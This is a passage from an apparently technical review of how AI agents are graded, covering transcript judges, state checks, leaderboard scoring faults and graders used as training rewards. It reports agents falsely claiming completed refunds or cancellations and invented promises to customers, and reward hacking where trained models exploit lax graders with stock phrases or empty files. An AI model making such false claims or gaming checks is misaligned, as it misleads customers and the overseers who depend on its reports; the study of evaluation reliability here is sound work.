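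The replies probably explain the difference between the planted and real stops. In a planted stop, the agent writes that it is looking into the request and will get back to the customer. In the 7 real stops that the step-checking judge missed, the agent looked up the order, did nothing further and replied as if it had resolved the request. Thirteen runs are too few for a reliable rate, and the rules that supplied the labels can't detect every fault. Even so, these runs are a good reason not to assume that a judge will catch an agent's own mistakes as often as planted ones.

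### The same work graded twice

Grading identical work more than once can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right score. Shi and colleagues gave Scale's judge three identical copies of one output, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, at most one of which can be right. The checking program gave all three copies the same score, but the 25 programs that missed the corrupted number show that a program can be consistent and still be wrong.

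Verdicts were also unstable in larger tests. When Li had three models judge the same code patches again, they repeated their earlier verdicts 88.5% to 92.4% of the time. Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on newer serving software, with random sampling turned off both times, and it made the same decision on only 289 of 400 runs. Its recall on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero. The judge that checked each step repeated 392 of its 400 decisions.

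A judge can also give a wrong score because it doesn't receive all of the work. Scale's judge gave only 0.5 to a reference memo that should have earned full marks. The software that prepared the judge's input had extracted the text and tables but not the charts. The judge still gave credit for the chart items, though it wrote that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". With the charts included, the memo scored 0.98, and the judge also caught a real error by another agent, whose chart showed a loss as a gain.

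### Whether the agent's claims sway a judge

Several studies suggest that judges accept what agents say about their own work. In the studies by Advani and by Xue and colleagues described earlier, confident endings and invented answers were associated with more favourable verdicts on failed runs. Li also cites studies by Yadavally and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues in which judges of code changes relied partly on the agent's reasoning.

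Such comparisons can't always isolate the effect of the claim. An agent that admits failure may also have done less, so a judge could rate its run lower without considering the closing message. Removing that message from Advani's transcripts didn't make the judges reliable.

In September 2026, Li tested the effect of the message directly on coding agents. The experiment covered 21 agents on 100 SWE-bench Verified issues, giving 2,100 patches. Each judge assessed every patch in three versions, presented in random order:

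- the issue and the patch alone;
- the same material with the agent's final message about that patch;
- the same material with a message the agent had written about a different issue.

The unrelated message is a placebo because it adds text in the agent's usual style without describing the patch. Li used the benchmark's tests as the reference and predicted that judges would accept more failed patches if they saw the agent's own message. The table compares results with and without the agent's own message.

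| Judge | Change in failed patches accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.47 points | −4.16 to +0.99 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.49 points | −2.84 to +1.67 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 points | −1.83 to +3.51 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and two are in the opposite direction from the prediction. After adjustment for testing three judges, every *p*-value is 1.0. The unrelated messages made no clear difference either. The intervals exclude average increases of more than about 1 to 3.5 points, so a small effect remains possible. Effects for particular agents could also be canceling out in the average. For Gemini, the change ranged from −20 to +11 points depending on the agent, but each figure is based on few patches.

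These results are compatible with the earlier studies because the judges had different evidence. Li's judges could see the whole patch, so a claim such as "the bug is fixed" added little. A web judge may have no screenshot of a hotel price, which leaves the agent's claim as its only evidence. Even without any message, Li's judges typically accepted 40% to 66% of failed patches in the main experiment. Li's test also added only a final message, and the agent's reasoning or the rest of the run might influence a judge more.

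A false claim can also matter even if it doesn't mislead the judge about anything else. A wrong message about a patch doesn't change the code, but a false promise to a customer is itself a mistake. Mohammadi's planted promises show how easily a judge can overlook one. In one run, the agent handled the refund correctly and then wrote that it had also cancelled a subscription, though the record showed no cancellation. The judge confirmed that each step followed the procedure and called the run clean with 92% confidence.

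The judge flagged all 8 promises of a €10 voucher but only 1 of the 42 other invented promises. In 11 of the 41 runs it missed, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it. Simply telling a judge to check claims against the record may not be enough, because the procedure Mohammadi gave this one already included the rule that a reply may assert only what the tool results support.

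## What grading errors do to comparisons between agents

People often grade agents to choose between them. A company wants to know whether a new version is better than the one it already runs, and a leaderboard ranks many agents. A grader can make many mistakes and still rank two agents correctly if its error rates are the same for both. If the rates differ, it can rank the worse agent higher.

### How a fall can look like a rise

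Let *p* be an agent's true success rate, FPR the grader's false-positive rate and TPR (true-positive rate) its recall. The passes consist of real successes, *p* · TPR, and undeserved ones, (1 − *p*) · FPR, so the judged success rate is

*q* = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · *p*.

If both error rates are the same for an old and a new version, FPR cancels when we subtract:

*q*_new − *q*_old = (TPR − FPR) · (*p*_new − *p*_old).

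As long as the grader passes successes more often than failures, the judged difference has the right sign but is too small. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, a true fall of 4 points looks like a fall of 2.8. Now suppose the grader passes more of the new version's failures:

| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Judged success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 55.0% |
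| New version | 46% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 57.6% |

The fall of 4 points now looks like a rise of 2.6. The judged difference has two parts:

*q*_new − *q*_old = (TPR_old − FPR_old) · (*p*_new − *p*_old) + δ,

δ = (TPR_new − TPR_old) · *p*_new + (FPR_new − FPR_old) · (1 − *p*_new).

Here the first part is −2.8 points and δ is 0.10 × 0.54, or +5.4 points. An increase in FPR from 20% to just over 25% would have been enough to hide the fall. A large difference is harder to reverse. If the new version had succeeded on only 30% of tasks, its judged rate would have been 48%, a fall of 7 points when the true fall was 20.

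A judge can have different error rates for two agents even when their identities are hidden from it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out that a judge's errors may depend on the length of a run or the kind of failure, and agents differ in both. It cites an analysis of *AgentRewardBench* in which three judges passed 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% of those among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but an agent that takes more steps would probably look worse than it is.

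### Correcting one agent with another's error rates

If we know the error rates, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) restates it for language-model judges. Someone has to label runs to measure the error rates, so evaluators may be tempted to label the old version's runs once and reuse those rates for the new version.

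In the example, this gives exactly 50% for the old version and (0.576 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 53.7%, for the new one. The new version's estimate is closer to the true 46% than the raw 57.6% was, but the comparison is worse because it now shows a rise of 3.7 points instead of 2.6, when the true change is a fall of 4. The correction undoes the shrinkage, but it also divides δ by TPR − FPR, which increases it from 5.4 points to 7.7. With a weaker judge, whose TPR − FPR is 0.30, the same δ would become 18 points.

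The correction works well when only the share of successes changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this case on comparisons of chatbot answers and found an average bias below 0.7 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example where correcting verdicts with shared error rates fails badly. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of two judges put Gemma about 12 points behind, and correcting both models with shared error rates put it 22 and 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (TPR − FPR was 0.09 and 0.18), but they did better on Qwen's. Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but one judge's interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.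 These judges were unusually poor, so the example shows that the method can fail but not how it usually performs.

Ameur and colleagues ran a partly simulated test with four agents. Correcting all four agents' scores with one set of error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, and the scores were off by up to 24.5 points. With human labels on a random sample of the runs, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

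### Twenty upgrades of coding agents

Li measured these effects on real coding agents, in the same study that tested agents' final messages. The main experiment covers 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. All of them use a simple agent program called mini-SWE-agent, but the releases, models or settings differ. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol judged each agent's patches for 250 issues. Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions to compare, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

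Among failed patches for the same issues, the judges passed those from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. GPT-6 Sol's false-positive rate ranged from 2% to 69% depending on the agent. Upgrading an agent therefore tends to raise the false-positive rate along with the true success rate, which exaggerates the improvement. On average, the judges favoured the new version by 2.8 points more than the tests did. Li later found the same pattern in eight submissions built on OpenHands, another agent program, though on the same 250 issues.

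Over all 35 agents, the judges' rankings were broadly right. They put roughly 86% to 90% of pairs in the same order as the tests did (Kendall's tau of 0.71 to 0.79). Decisions about single upgrades were less reliable. The tests established an improvement in 9 of the 20 pairs and were inconclusive in the other 11. Of the judges' 60 decisions, 11 differed from the tests. In eight of these, the judge's 95% interval indicated an upgrade that the tests could not establish, and in three it missed one that they had. For example, a new configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved issues at a rate 0.4 points lower than the old one, but two judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

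Six of the eight unproven upgrades also had positive differences in the tests, so some may be real improvements that 250 issues are too few to confirm. The judges disagreed with the tests in only 11 of 60 cases, compared with about a third of cases for a simulated judge with the same error rates for every agent. Such a judge shrinks differences and so misses real improvements, whereas the actual judges mostly erred by overstating the evidence that an upgrade had worked.

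Correcting with the old version's error rates raised the average error in the difference between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 cases. More than a third of the corrected success rates fell below 0% or above 100%. The judges' median TPR − FPR was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied errors by roughly three to five. Part of the increase is noise, since the correction also increased the simulated judges' error, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 5.2. The increase also varied by judge. The error for Claude Opus 5.5, which judged only 87% of the patches because of an outage, rose from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

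These comparisons treat the test results as correct, although the tests pass some wrong patches and fail some correct ones. If the tests wrongly failed more patches from strong agents, the judges would seem to err more on those agents. To check for this, Li had GPT-5.5 review 175 failed patches that most judges had passed, with the developers' own fix for comparison. It disagreed with the test result for 41 of them (23%), but no more often for stronger agents. Faulty tests are therefore less likely to explain the pattern, though the reviewer was another language model and no person has yet checked the patches.

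### Close pairs and different definitions of success

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) found the same contrast between rankings and close decisions in customer service. They ran 25 agents on τ²-bench and compared a judge's scores with the benchmark's own. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' benchmark scores were less than 10 points apart, the judge ranked them in the opposite order in 27 of 87 pairs (31%), compared with under 1% of pairs further apart. Averaging four judges also gave 27 errors in 87, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. Leaving pairs unranked when their judged difference was within the noise cut the error rate among the remaining pairs to 14.8%.

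The judge may not be responsible for all of the 31%. Each agent had about 148 runs, which gives its benchmark score a standard error of about 4 points, so the lower-scoring agent in a close pair may be the better one. Even a perfect grader can't show which agent is better if there are too few tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined the 45 pairs among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that 39 had no established winner, which required a lead of at least 2 points with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

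A judge can also reverse a comparison by applying a different definition of success. On the retail tasks of the original τ-bench, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet when graded by the database. When Li had GPT-6 Sol judge the same conversations, GPT-4o scored 17.8 points higher than Claude, with an interval that excluded zero. The policy forbids agents to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The database score doesn't depend on this rule, but Li instructed the judge to require compliance with the policy.

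Across the retail and airline tasks, GPT-6 Sol rejected about 90% of Claude's successful conversations and 68% of GPT-4o's. It cited the rule in almost a third of the Claude rejections and in none of the GPT-4o rejections. If it had passed the conversations where it cited the rule, it would have rejected about 61% of Claude's successes, a smaller share than GPT-4o's 68%. The rule is therefore enough to explain the judge's preference for GPT-4o, and whether that preference is a mistake depends on how much the company cares about the rule.

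### Runs that nobody graded

State checks can distort rankings too, even when the rule they apply is sound. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated scores from the records that two public leaderboards had released, without rerunning any agents. One of them, Princeton HAL's leaderboard for the airline tasks of τ-bench, compares Tool-Calling, an agent program written for that benchmark, with a general-purpose program called the Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling across the nine models that HAL ran with both programs. A reader could easily conclude that a general agent does much worse on specialised work.

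The benchmark compares databases only when a conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent a closing message and exited without waiting for a reply, so the comparison never ran, and HAL stored the run as a failure. The benchmark graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's, so the Generalist would have scored about 51% even if it had solved every task.

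Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to the missing runs. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, where an agent that does nothing also passes. But Tool-Calling also gets credit for such runs, so treating the agents equally means counting them for the Generalist too. On tasks that do require a change, the Generalist's rate rose from 28% to 33%, and all 23 newly passed runs contained the required change. The agents tie when results for the nine models are combined, but the Generalist still trails with seven of the individual models, mostly by a few points.

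Many of the saved records also contain actions the agent never took, which a transcript judge would mistake for the agent's work. To work out the correct final state, the grader runs the reference actions through the same software that logs the agent's actions, and the log doesn't distinguish the two. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record shows the complete correct solution.

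### Old runs under a new grader

When benchmark builders repair a grader, they have to decide what to do with old scores. τ²-bench lets users regrade saved runs with new code. For telecom tasks, the program checks for one particular agent name to determine whether the agent worked alone or with a simulated customer. Four files came from an agent with a slightly different name, so the program rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed action on the customer's phone failed. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. The program printed warnings about individual calls but still returned a score.

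Correct fixes to a grader also change rankings. Sierra fixed the grading of the banking tasks and announced that old and new scores were not comparable. Gemini 3 Flash then moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth without any new runs. Liu applied a revision of 14 airline tasks to old runs, which changed 77 of 800 verdicts and reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a leaderboard grades some entries before such a revision and others after it, part of the difference between their scores comes from the change in grading.

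Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, rescored saved outputs from several benchmarks, changing only the scoring rule. Scores moved by up to 20.9 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks on τ-bench.

### Making comparisons safer

The best protection against unequal judge errors is to check a random sample of the outputs now under comparison. Some teams regularly give a judge the same set of old, labelled outputs. Li notes that this can reveal a change in the judge, but it can't reveal mistakes that only the new version's outputs provoke. Li instead recommends drawing tasks at random and establishing the true result of both versions on each one, by running tests or asking experts. The estimate of the difference between versions is then

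*D* = *T*_sample + λ · (*J*_all − *J*_sample),

where *T*_sample is the true difference on the sampled tasks, and *J*_all and *J*_sample are the judged differences on all tasks and on the sample. The weight λ sets how much the judge counts. Suppose the judge reports a rise of 2.6 points on all tasks and 3 points on the sample, where the truth is a fall of 4. With λ = 1, the estimate is −4 + 2.6 − 3, or −4.4 points. Because the sample is random, the judge's bias cancels out on average whatever its error rates are.

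However, the judge saves little labelling. With 80 sampled tasks on SWE-bench, the 95% interval was 14.9 points wide without the judge, 19.8 with the judge weighted at λ = 1, and 14.2 with the best weight. A team would need to check about 217 tasks in a benchmark of 300 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions whose results differ on a quarter of the tasks. A fairly good judge would reduce that to about 202. For many close upgrades, teams won't be able to determine from the benchmark which version is better.

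Missing grades are much easier to catch. Liu proposes that leaderboards print the share of runs that the grader scored. Readers who saw "30%, with 51% graded" would have known to be cautious about the Generalist's score. This is not yet common practice. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings within five weeks and now label the Generalist's scores as lower bounds, but the published numbers had not changed as of early November 2026.

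Liu also recommends listing the exact versions of the grader and task data next to every score, and publishing a list of changed verdicts after any regrading. The regrading program should stop with an error if too many replayed actions give different results from the original run. That check would have caught the telecom fault. Sierra published before-and-after tables for the banking repair, and since version 2.0 of τ²-bench it has kept old and new results on separate leaderboard pages.

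## How deployed services and training runs choose a grader

A benchmark can compare a whole database with a reference state because only the agent and the simulated customer change anything during a run. In a live shop, warehouse staff mark parcels as sent and other customers place orders while the agent is talking, so a reference state written for one conversation would be out of date before the conversation ended. The right outcome also depends on the company's current policy and the details of the order, so last week's answer to a refund request may be wrong today.

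### One refund, checked without a reference state

A company can still learn a lot from its own records. Suppose a customer paid €95 for a kettle and a toaster, and the kettle, which cost €60, arrived damaged. The customer asks for a refund, and the agent replies that it has refunded €60. (This case is invented.) If the company logs every write together with the account that made it, a program can test four conditions:

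| Condition | What the program reads | Fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The refund exists | Refunds the agent's account made on this order during the conversation | The agent claimed a refund it never made |
| The amount and destination are right | The refund, the kettle's price and the original card | The agent refunded all €95 |
| The agent made only permitted kinds of change | The agent's writes and a list of what a refund request allows | The agent also cancelled the toaster |
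| The refund follows the policy | Delivery date, return period and earlier refunds | The agent refunded the same kettle twice |

The first condition has to name the agent's account. Otherwise, if a colleague on the phone had already refunded the kettle, the program would pass an agent that did nothing. The third condition is a finer version of the two-fact check on the airline tasks, which tested only whether any write had occurred. It replaces the comparison of whole databases, but it misses changes that other software makes in response, such as a rule that cancels the whole order after any refund. None of the conditions can establish that the kettle was damaged.

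Timing causes another problem, because a refund can take days. Here are the verdicts of two versions of the first condition on an agent that submitted the refund correctly:

| When the program looks | Refund record | Version that requires "paid" | Version that accepts "pending" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one second | Not yet visible | Fail | Fail |
| After one minute | Pending | Fail | Pass |
| After three days, card valid | Paid | Pass | Pass |
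| After three days, card closed | Rejected | Fail | Fail |

The record can be invisible at first because programs often read a copy of the database that lags slightly behind. After one minute, the strict version fails every correct run, while the lenient one passes refunds that the bank will later reject. The program needs a third verdict, "undecided", and has to check again later. It should also separate submitting the refund, which the agent controls, from the money arriving. After one minute, the agent can truthfully say that it has submitted the refund, but not that the money is back on the customer's card.

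### A transcript judge on an ordering agent

Someone has to write conditions like these for each type of request, whereas a transcript judge can read any conversation. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined how many faults automated checking caught in a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. A program generated the conversations from 34 kinds of scenario for a Singapore coffee brand, in English and Mandarin, and most had five to nine customer messages.

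The judge gave each conversation a pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could note a suspected bug. A separate gate determined whether the conversation counted as a failure. For comparison, an analyst read the full conversations and tool calls and recorded a pattern only if the same fault recurred.

In one batch, the automated system caught 2 of the 9 patterns that the analyst found (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The correction for judge error described in the previous section depends on reported failures, so it can't be used when there are none.

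We can learn less about the judge from these results than the paper's title suggests, because the gate never used the judge's scores. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. The judge wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The judge had no category for such problems, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". None of the 125 notes made the gate fail a conversation.

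Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate. That would catch more faults but probably also raise many false alarms. Two annotators labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and together they flagged 16 different conversations (20%). The judge wrote notes on 57% of its conversations. If the 80 are typical, about two thirds of the notes concern conversations in which neither annotator saw a defect, though each annotator also missed some real defects.

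The paper also rates how well the judge catches different faults, according to how much of the conversation is needed to recognise them.

| Fault | What is needed to see it | Caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | One turn | Medium |
| Reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| Wrong price or total | One turn and the cart data | Low |
| Item in the cart that nobody ordered | Several turns | Low |
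| Order placed without confirmation, or confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very low |
| Agent loses track of what it last proposed | The whole session | Almost none |

In one scenario, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, then tells the agent to confirm the order. Judging the result requires knowing what the agent proposed three turns earlier. A program could check this by saving the cart the agent last read back to the customer and comparing it with the order placed.

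The ratings are rough descriptions of typical cases, not measured rates. They also fit poorly with the 114 notes about carts and confirmations, which suggest that the model often noticed problems across turns. The study is therefore only weak evidence that judges can't follow state through a conversation, though it is good evidence that a company can lose its judge's warnings.

### Counting silence as a resolution

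Some companies instead use the customer's behaviour to decide whether a case is resolved. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, charges $0.99 for each resolution. According to its documentation, *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher), a resolution is confirmed if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks" after Fin's last answer, and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help.

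If a customer is frustrated with the answer and leaves, the conversation counts as an assumed resolution unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the case to a person. Intercom deducts the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. A conversation doesn't count as resolved if Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replied. However, when Fin is set to collect information before a handover, a conversation still counts as resolved if the customer asks for a person but doesn't supply the information.

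A colleague stepping in doesn't necessarily prevent a charge either. Intercom told customers at an event in May 2025 that it would prevent one, then later corrected this in a forum thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, started by the user bosbeest.

Silence shows that the customer didn't ask for more help in that conversation. The answer may have worked, or the customer may have given up, phoned instead or not yet noticed a problem. Suppose 300 of 1,000 conversations end in thanks, 400 in silence and 300 with a handover. Counting silence as resolution gives a rate of 70%, but if a quarter of the silent customers had given up, it should be 60%.

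Even a customer's thanks are weak evidence of success when the agent was supposed to change something. If Fin falsely told the kettle's owner that the refund was on its way, the owner would probably thank it, and the conversation would count as a confirmed resolution. The rule works better for questions, where the customer can often tell whether the answer helped, and for billing, where both parties need a rule they can apply to every conversation.

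Intercom reports assumed and confirmed resolution rates separately, along with a customer experience score, so a company using Fin can see what share of its resolutions were counted only because the customer didn't reply. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* gives a stricter definition that also requires the agent to carry out the necessary actions and confirm the result with the customer. The company would still need checks like those on the refund to verify the actions.

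### When the grader supplies the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grading error therefore changes what the agent does next. Many training runs compare several attempts at the same task. In the simplest version, attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the advantage

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*,

where *r̄* is the average reward of the group. Training reinforces attempts with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, of which A and B succeed and the other six fail:

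| Attempt | Correct grader | Grader also passes C | Grader fails B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (success) | +0.75 | +0.625 | +0.875 |
| B (success) | +0.75 | +0.625 | −0.125 |
| C (failure) | −0.25 | +0.625 | −0.125 |
| Each of the other five failures | −0.25 | −0.375 | −0.125 |

After the false positive, training reinforces C as strongly as the real successes. After the false negative, training slightly discourages B, as it would a failure. If the grader failed both A and B, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the task. If a team instead trains the model to imitate passed runs, a false negative removes a good example from the training data and a false positive adds a bad one.

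*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models how an agent learns when such errors are random. In this model, the agent improves if *J* = TPR − FPR is above zero and gets worse if it is below. *J* also determines how much grader errors shrink the measured gap between two agents. On Im's customer-service runs, *J* was about 0.64 for the database score and 0.05 for the main judge. An agent trained on that judge's verdicts would get almost no useful signal, even if the judge's errors were random.

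Grading errors that an agent can learn to trigger are more dangerous than random ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies, mostly of models trained on mathematics and code. In one, a model trained with rewards randomly flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors, although another model collapsed when 30% were flipped. In an arithmetic experiment, the grader rewarded any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. In a third study, a language-model judge tended to accept stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

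False negatives also harm training, but less. In another study in the survey, a model scored 51.8% after training with a checker that rejected some correct answers, and 54.5% after training with those rejections corrected.

False positives don't always make training collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on code tests that pass some wrong programs. The share of wrong code that earned a reward stayed flat, and the models still improved. A gap in a test does the most damage if the model encounters it often enough to learn to exploit it.

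A transcript judge that accepts unsupported claims can train an agent to make more of them. A state check doesn't depend on those claims, but an agent can learn to satisfy a loosely written condition without finishing the task. For example, if the check requires only that a report exists, an empty file passes.

### Generating tasks together with their checks

Writing state checks by hand is slow. In *We Spent a Year Building Verifiable Training Tasks for GUI Agents* (Wang, 2026), experts with PhD-level training each produced three to five verified tasks a day. In *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents generated 32,112 tasks for 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation web applications. At the experts' rate, one person would need more than 25 years to produce that many. Unlike live websites, the imitation web applications can be reset. They return the state before and after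 a run and a list of the differences, leaving out fields such as the time of the last visit.

For each task, one coding agent, the Generator, builds the starting state and a finished state. Another, the Discriminator, writes the check without access to the Generator's scripts. An agent that did both jobs would tend to check its own construction steps instead of the task. The pipeline accepts the result only if both scripts run, the check gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished state, and a scan finds no forbidden shortcuts, such as giving points just because a file exists. The agents have up to five rounds to meet these conditions.

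Several language models then vote on each task, and this step removed about 3,100 tasks. In the final stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts the tasks, and a judge that sees the final screenshot reviews the check's scores. If the judge and the check disagree too much, the check goes back for repair. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks, including those that Claude never solved, some of which may have been sound but hard.

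The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models on 10,858 of the tasks, after a warm-up in which the models imitated successful runs by Claude.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before and after | WebArena, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.5% → 62.1% | 40.8% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2% → 72.6% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

The smaller model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified after the warm-up, so imitation alone doesn't explain its gain. The improvement is smaller on WebArena, whose sites were not in the training set, and the larger model's 2-point gain could be chance. *SCALECUA* (2026) takes a similar approach. It generated more than 24,000 tasks with checks, kept nearly 3,000 high-quality ones for reinforcement learning, and reached 68.7% on OSWorld.

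*CUA-Gym* acknowledges that some of its checks may be too loose, but it gives no false-positive or false-negative rate for them. A check that passes the finished state may also accept a nearly correct one, as the office-work programs did when they missed a corrupted number. One line in the paper's template for web checks awards a quarter of the credit if a certain message has changed, whatever the new text is.

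The best evidence that the generated checks are reliable is indirect. Training reward and success on OSWorld-Verified rose together in runs with 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, which Wang takes as a sign that the agents weren't exploiting the checks. People wrote OSWorld's checks separately, so an agent that had only learned tricks that worked on the generated checks would have improved in training but not on the benchmark. The joint rise makes large-scale exploitation unlikely, but it doesn't show how many rewards were wrong.

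### Learned judges as rewards

A learned judge needs no separate program for each task. *Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* addresses the concern that judges favour fluent behaviour and pass failed runs. It trains the judge and the agent in turns. The judge learns to prefer the action from a trusted demonstration over the agent's own alternative at the same point in the task. The judge then scores every step of the agent's runs, and each run's reward is its lowest step score or a smoothed version of that minimum.

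Using the lowest score makes it hard for one fluent stretch to hide a serious mistake, but it can unfairly penalize long runs. If the judge wrongly marked down 2% of good steps at random, about 45% of perfect 30-step runs would contain at least one wrongly marked step. The abstract reports state-of-the-art precision on *AgentRewardBench* but gives no figure and doesn't mention recall. It describes the trained agent only as competitive on ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can find the right element on a screen, and on Mind2Web, which compares actions with demonstrations. Neither benchmark measures whether an agent leaves the right final state, so these results can't be compared with CUA-Gym's.

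A different group, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), ran a more direct test in *VeriCUA*. They trained the same small agent on 206 OSWorld tasks with three different judges as the reward, then counted how many of 280 tasks it solved at least once in four attempts.

| Judge used as the reward | Tasks solved, of 280 |
|---|---|
| None (agent before training) | 123 |
| ZeroGUI, which reads screenshots | 127 |
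| Untrained version of VeriCUA's judge | 128 |
| Trained version of VeriCUA's judge | 132 |

VeriCUA's judge can call a second model to inspect the application, but it tried this for only about 4% to 6% of verdicts during this training, so it mostly judged from the transcript. Measured against OSWorld's own checks, training lowered the judge's false-negative rate from 10.0% to 4.6% and raised overall agreement from 77.8% to 81.4%.

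Most of the remaining errors were of the more dangerous kind, in which the judge rewards a failed run. The trained judge disagreed with the checks on 18.6% of runs. At most 4.6 percentage points of that were successes the judge missed, and at most 0.4 were unresolved verdicts. In at least 13.6% of all runs, then, the judge gave a reward when the check had recorded a failure. Some of these rewards may have been deserved, since OSWorld's checks also reject correct work.

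The agent still improved, so a judge with this many errors can be a usable reward, at least in a short training run. But the trained judge's lead over the untrained one is only four tasks, and no agent in the comparison learned from the state checks, so the experiment doesn't show how much the judge's errors reduced the agent's improvement. For software that a team can copy and reset, generated state checks have the stronger results so far. Learned judges are most useful for tasks whose outcomes a program can't check. Teams that use them should have people regularly review some of the rewarded runs, because an agent may have found a way to earn rewards without doing the task.

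## Judges that inspect the environment, and combined graders

A state check works only if someone has written down the correct result, and a transcript judge can't see what the transcript leaves out. A third kind of grader partly avoids both problems. After the agent has stopped, a language model opens files, queries databases and visits web pages, choosing what to look at. Papers usually call this "agent-as-a-judge"; a plainer name is "inspecting judge".

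### From a criterion to a verdict

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, follow one such judge step by step. The agent's task was to find every date in 2024 in a folder of files and list the dates in chronological order in a new file, `timeline.txt`. The judge took 22 steps, including these:

| Question | Tool call | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the file exist? | List the folder | The listing includes `timeline.txt` | Yes |
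| Are the entries genuine? | Open three of the files it cites | They contain dates in 2024 | Yes |
| Is the order right? | Open `timeline.txt` | It runs from January to December | Apparently |
| Is any date missing? | Open four other files | They contain no dates in 2024 | No |

The judge passed the run. It based each conclusion on the folder rather than on what the agent reported. But to check the order, it compared only the first three entries and the last. A short program would compare every entry with the next, so a state check is better suited to checking the order.

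A judge that inspects the environment should have read-only access to all of it. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, point out that a judge with unrestricted access could alter the work it is grading. Their judge starts after the agent has finished, works on a temporary copy of the files under a separate user account, and has no tools that can modify the agent's work. The judge in *AJ-Bench* had more freedom in office applications, where it could click, drag and type in a replayed copy of the run. In one task, the agent had to move a picture to the right side of a slide, and the judge clicked on the picture to confirm its position. If the judge had accidentally dragged the picture, it would have graded its own change instead of the agent's work.

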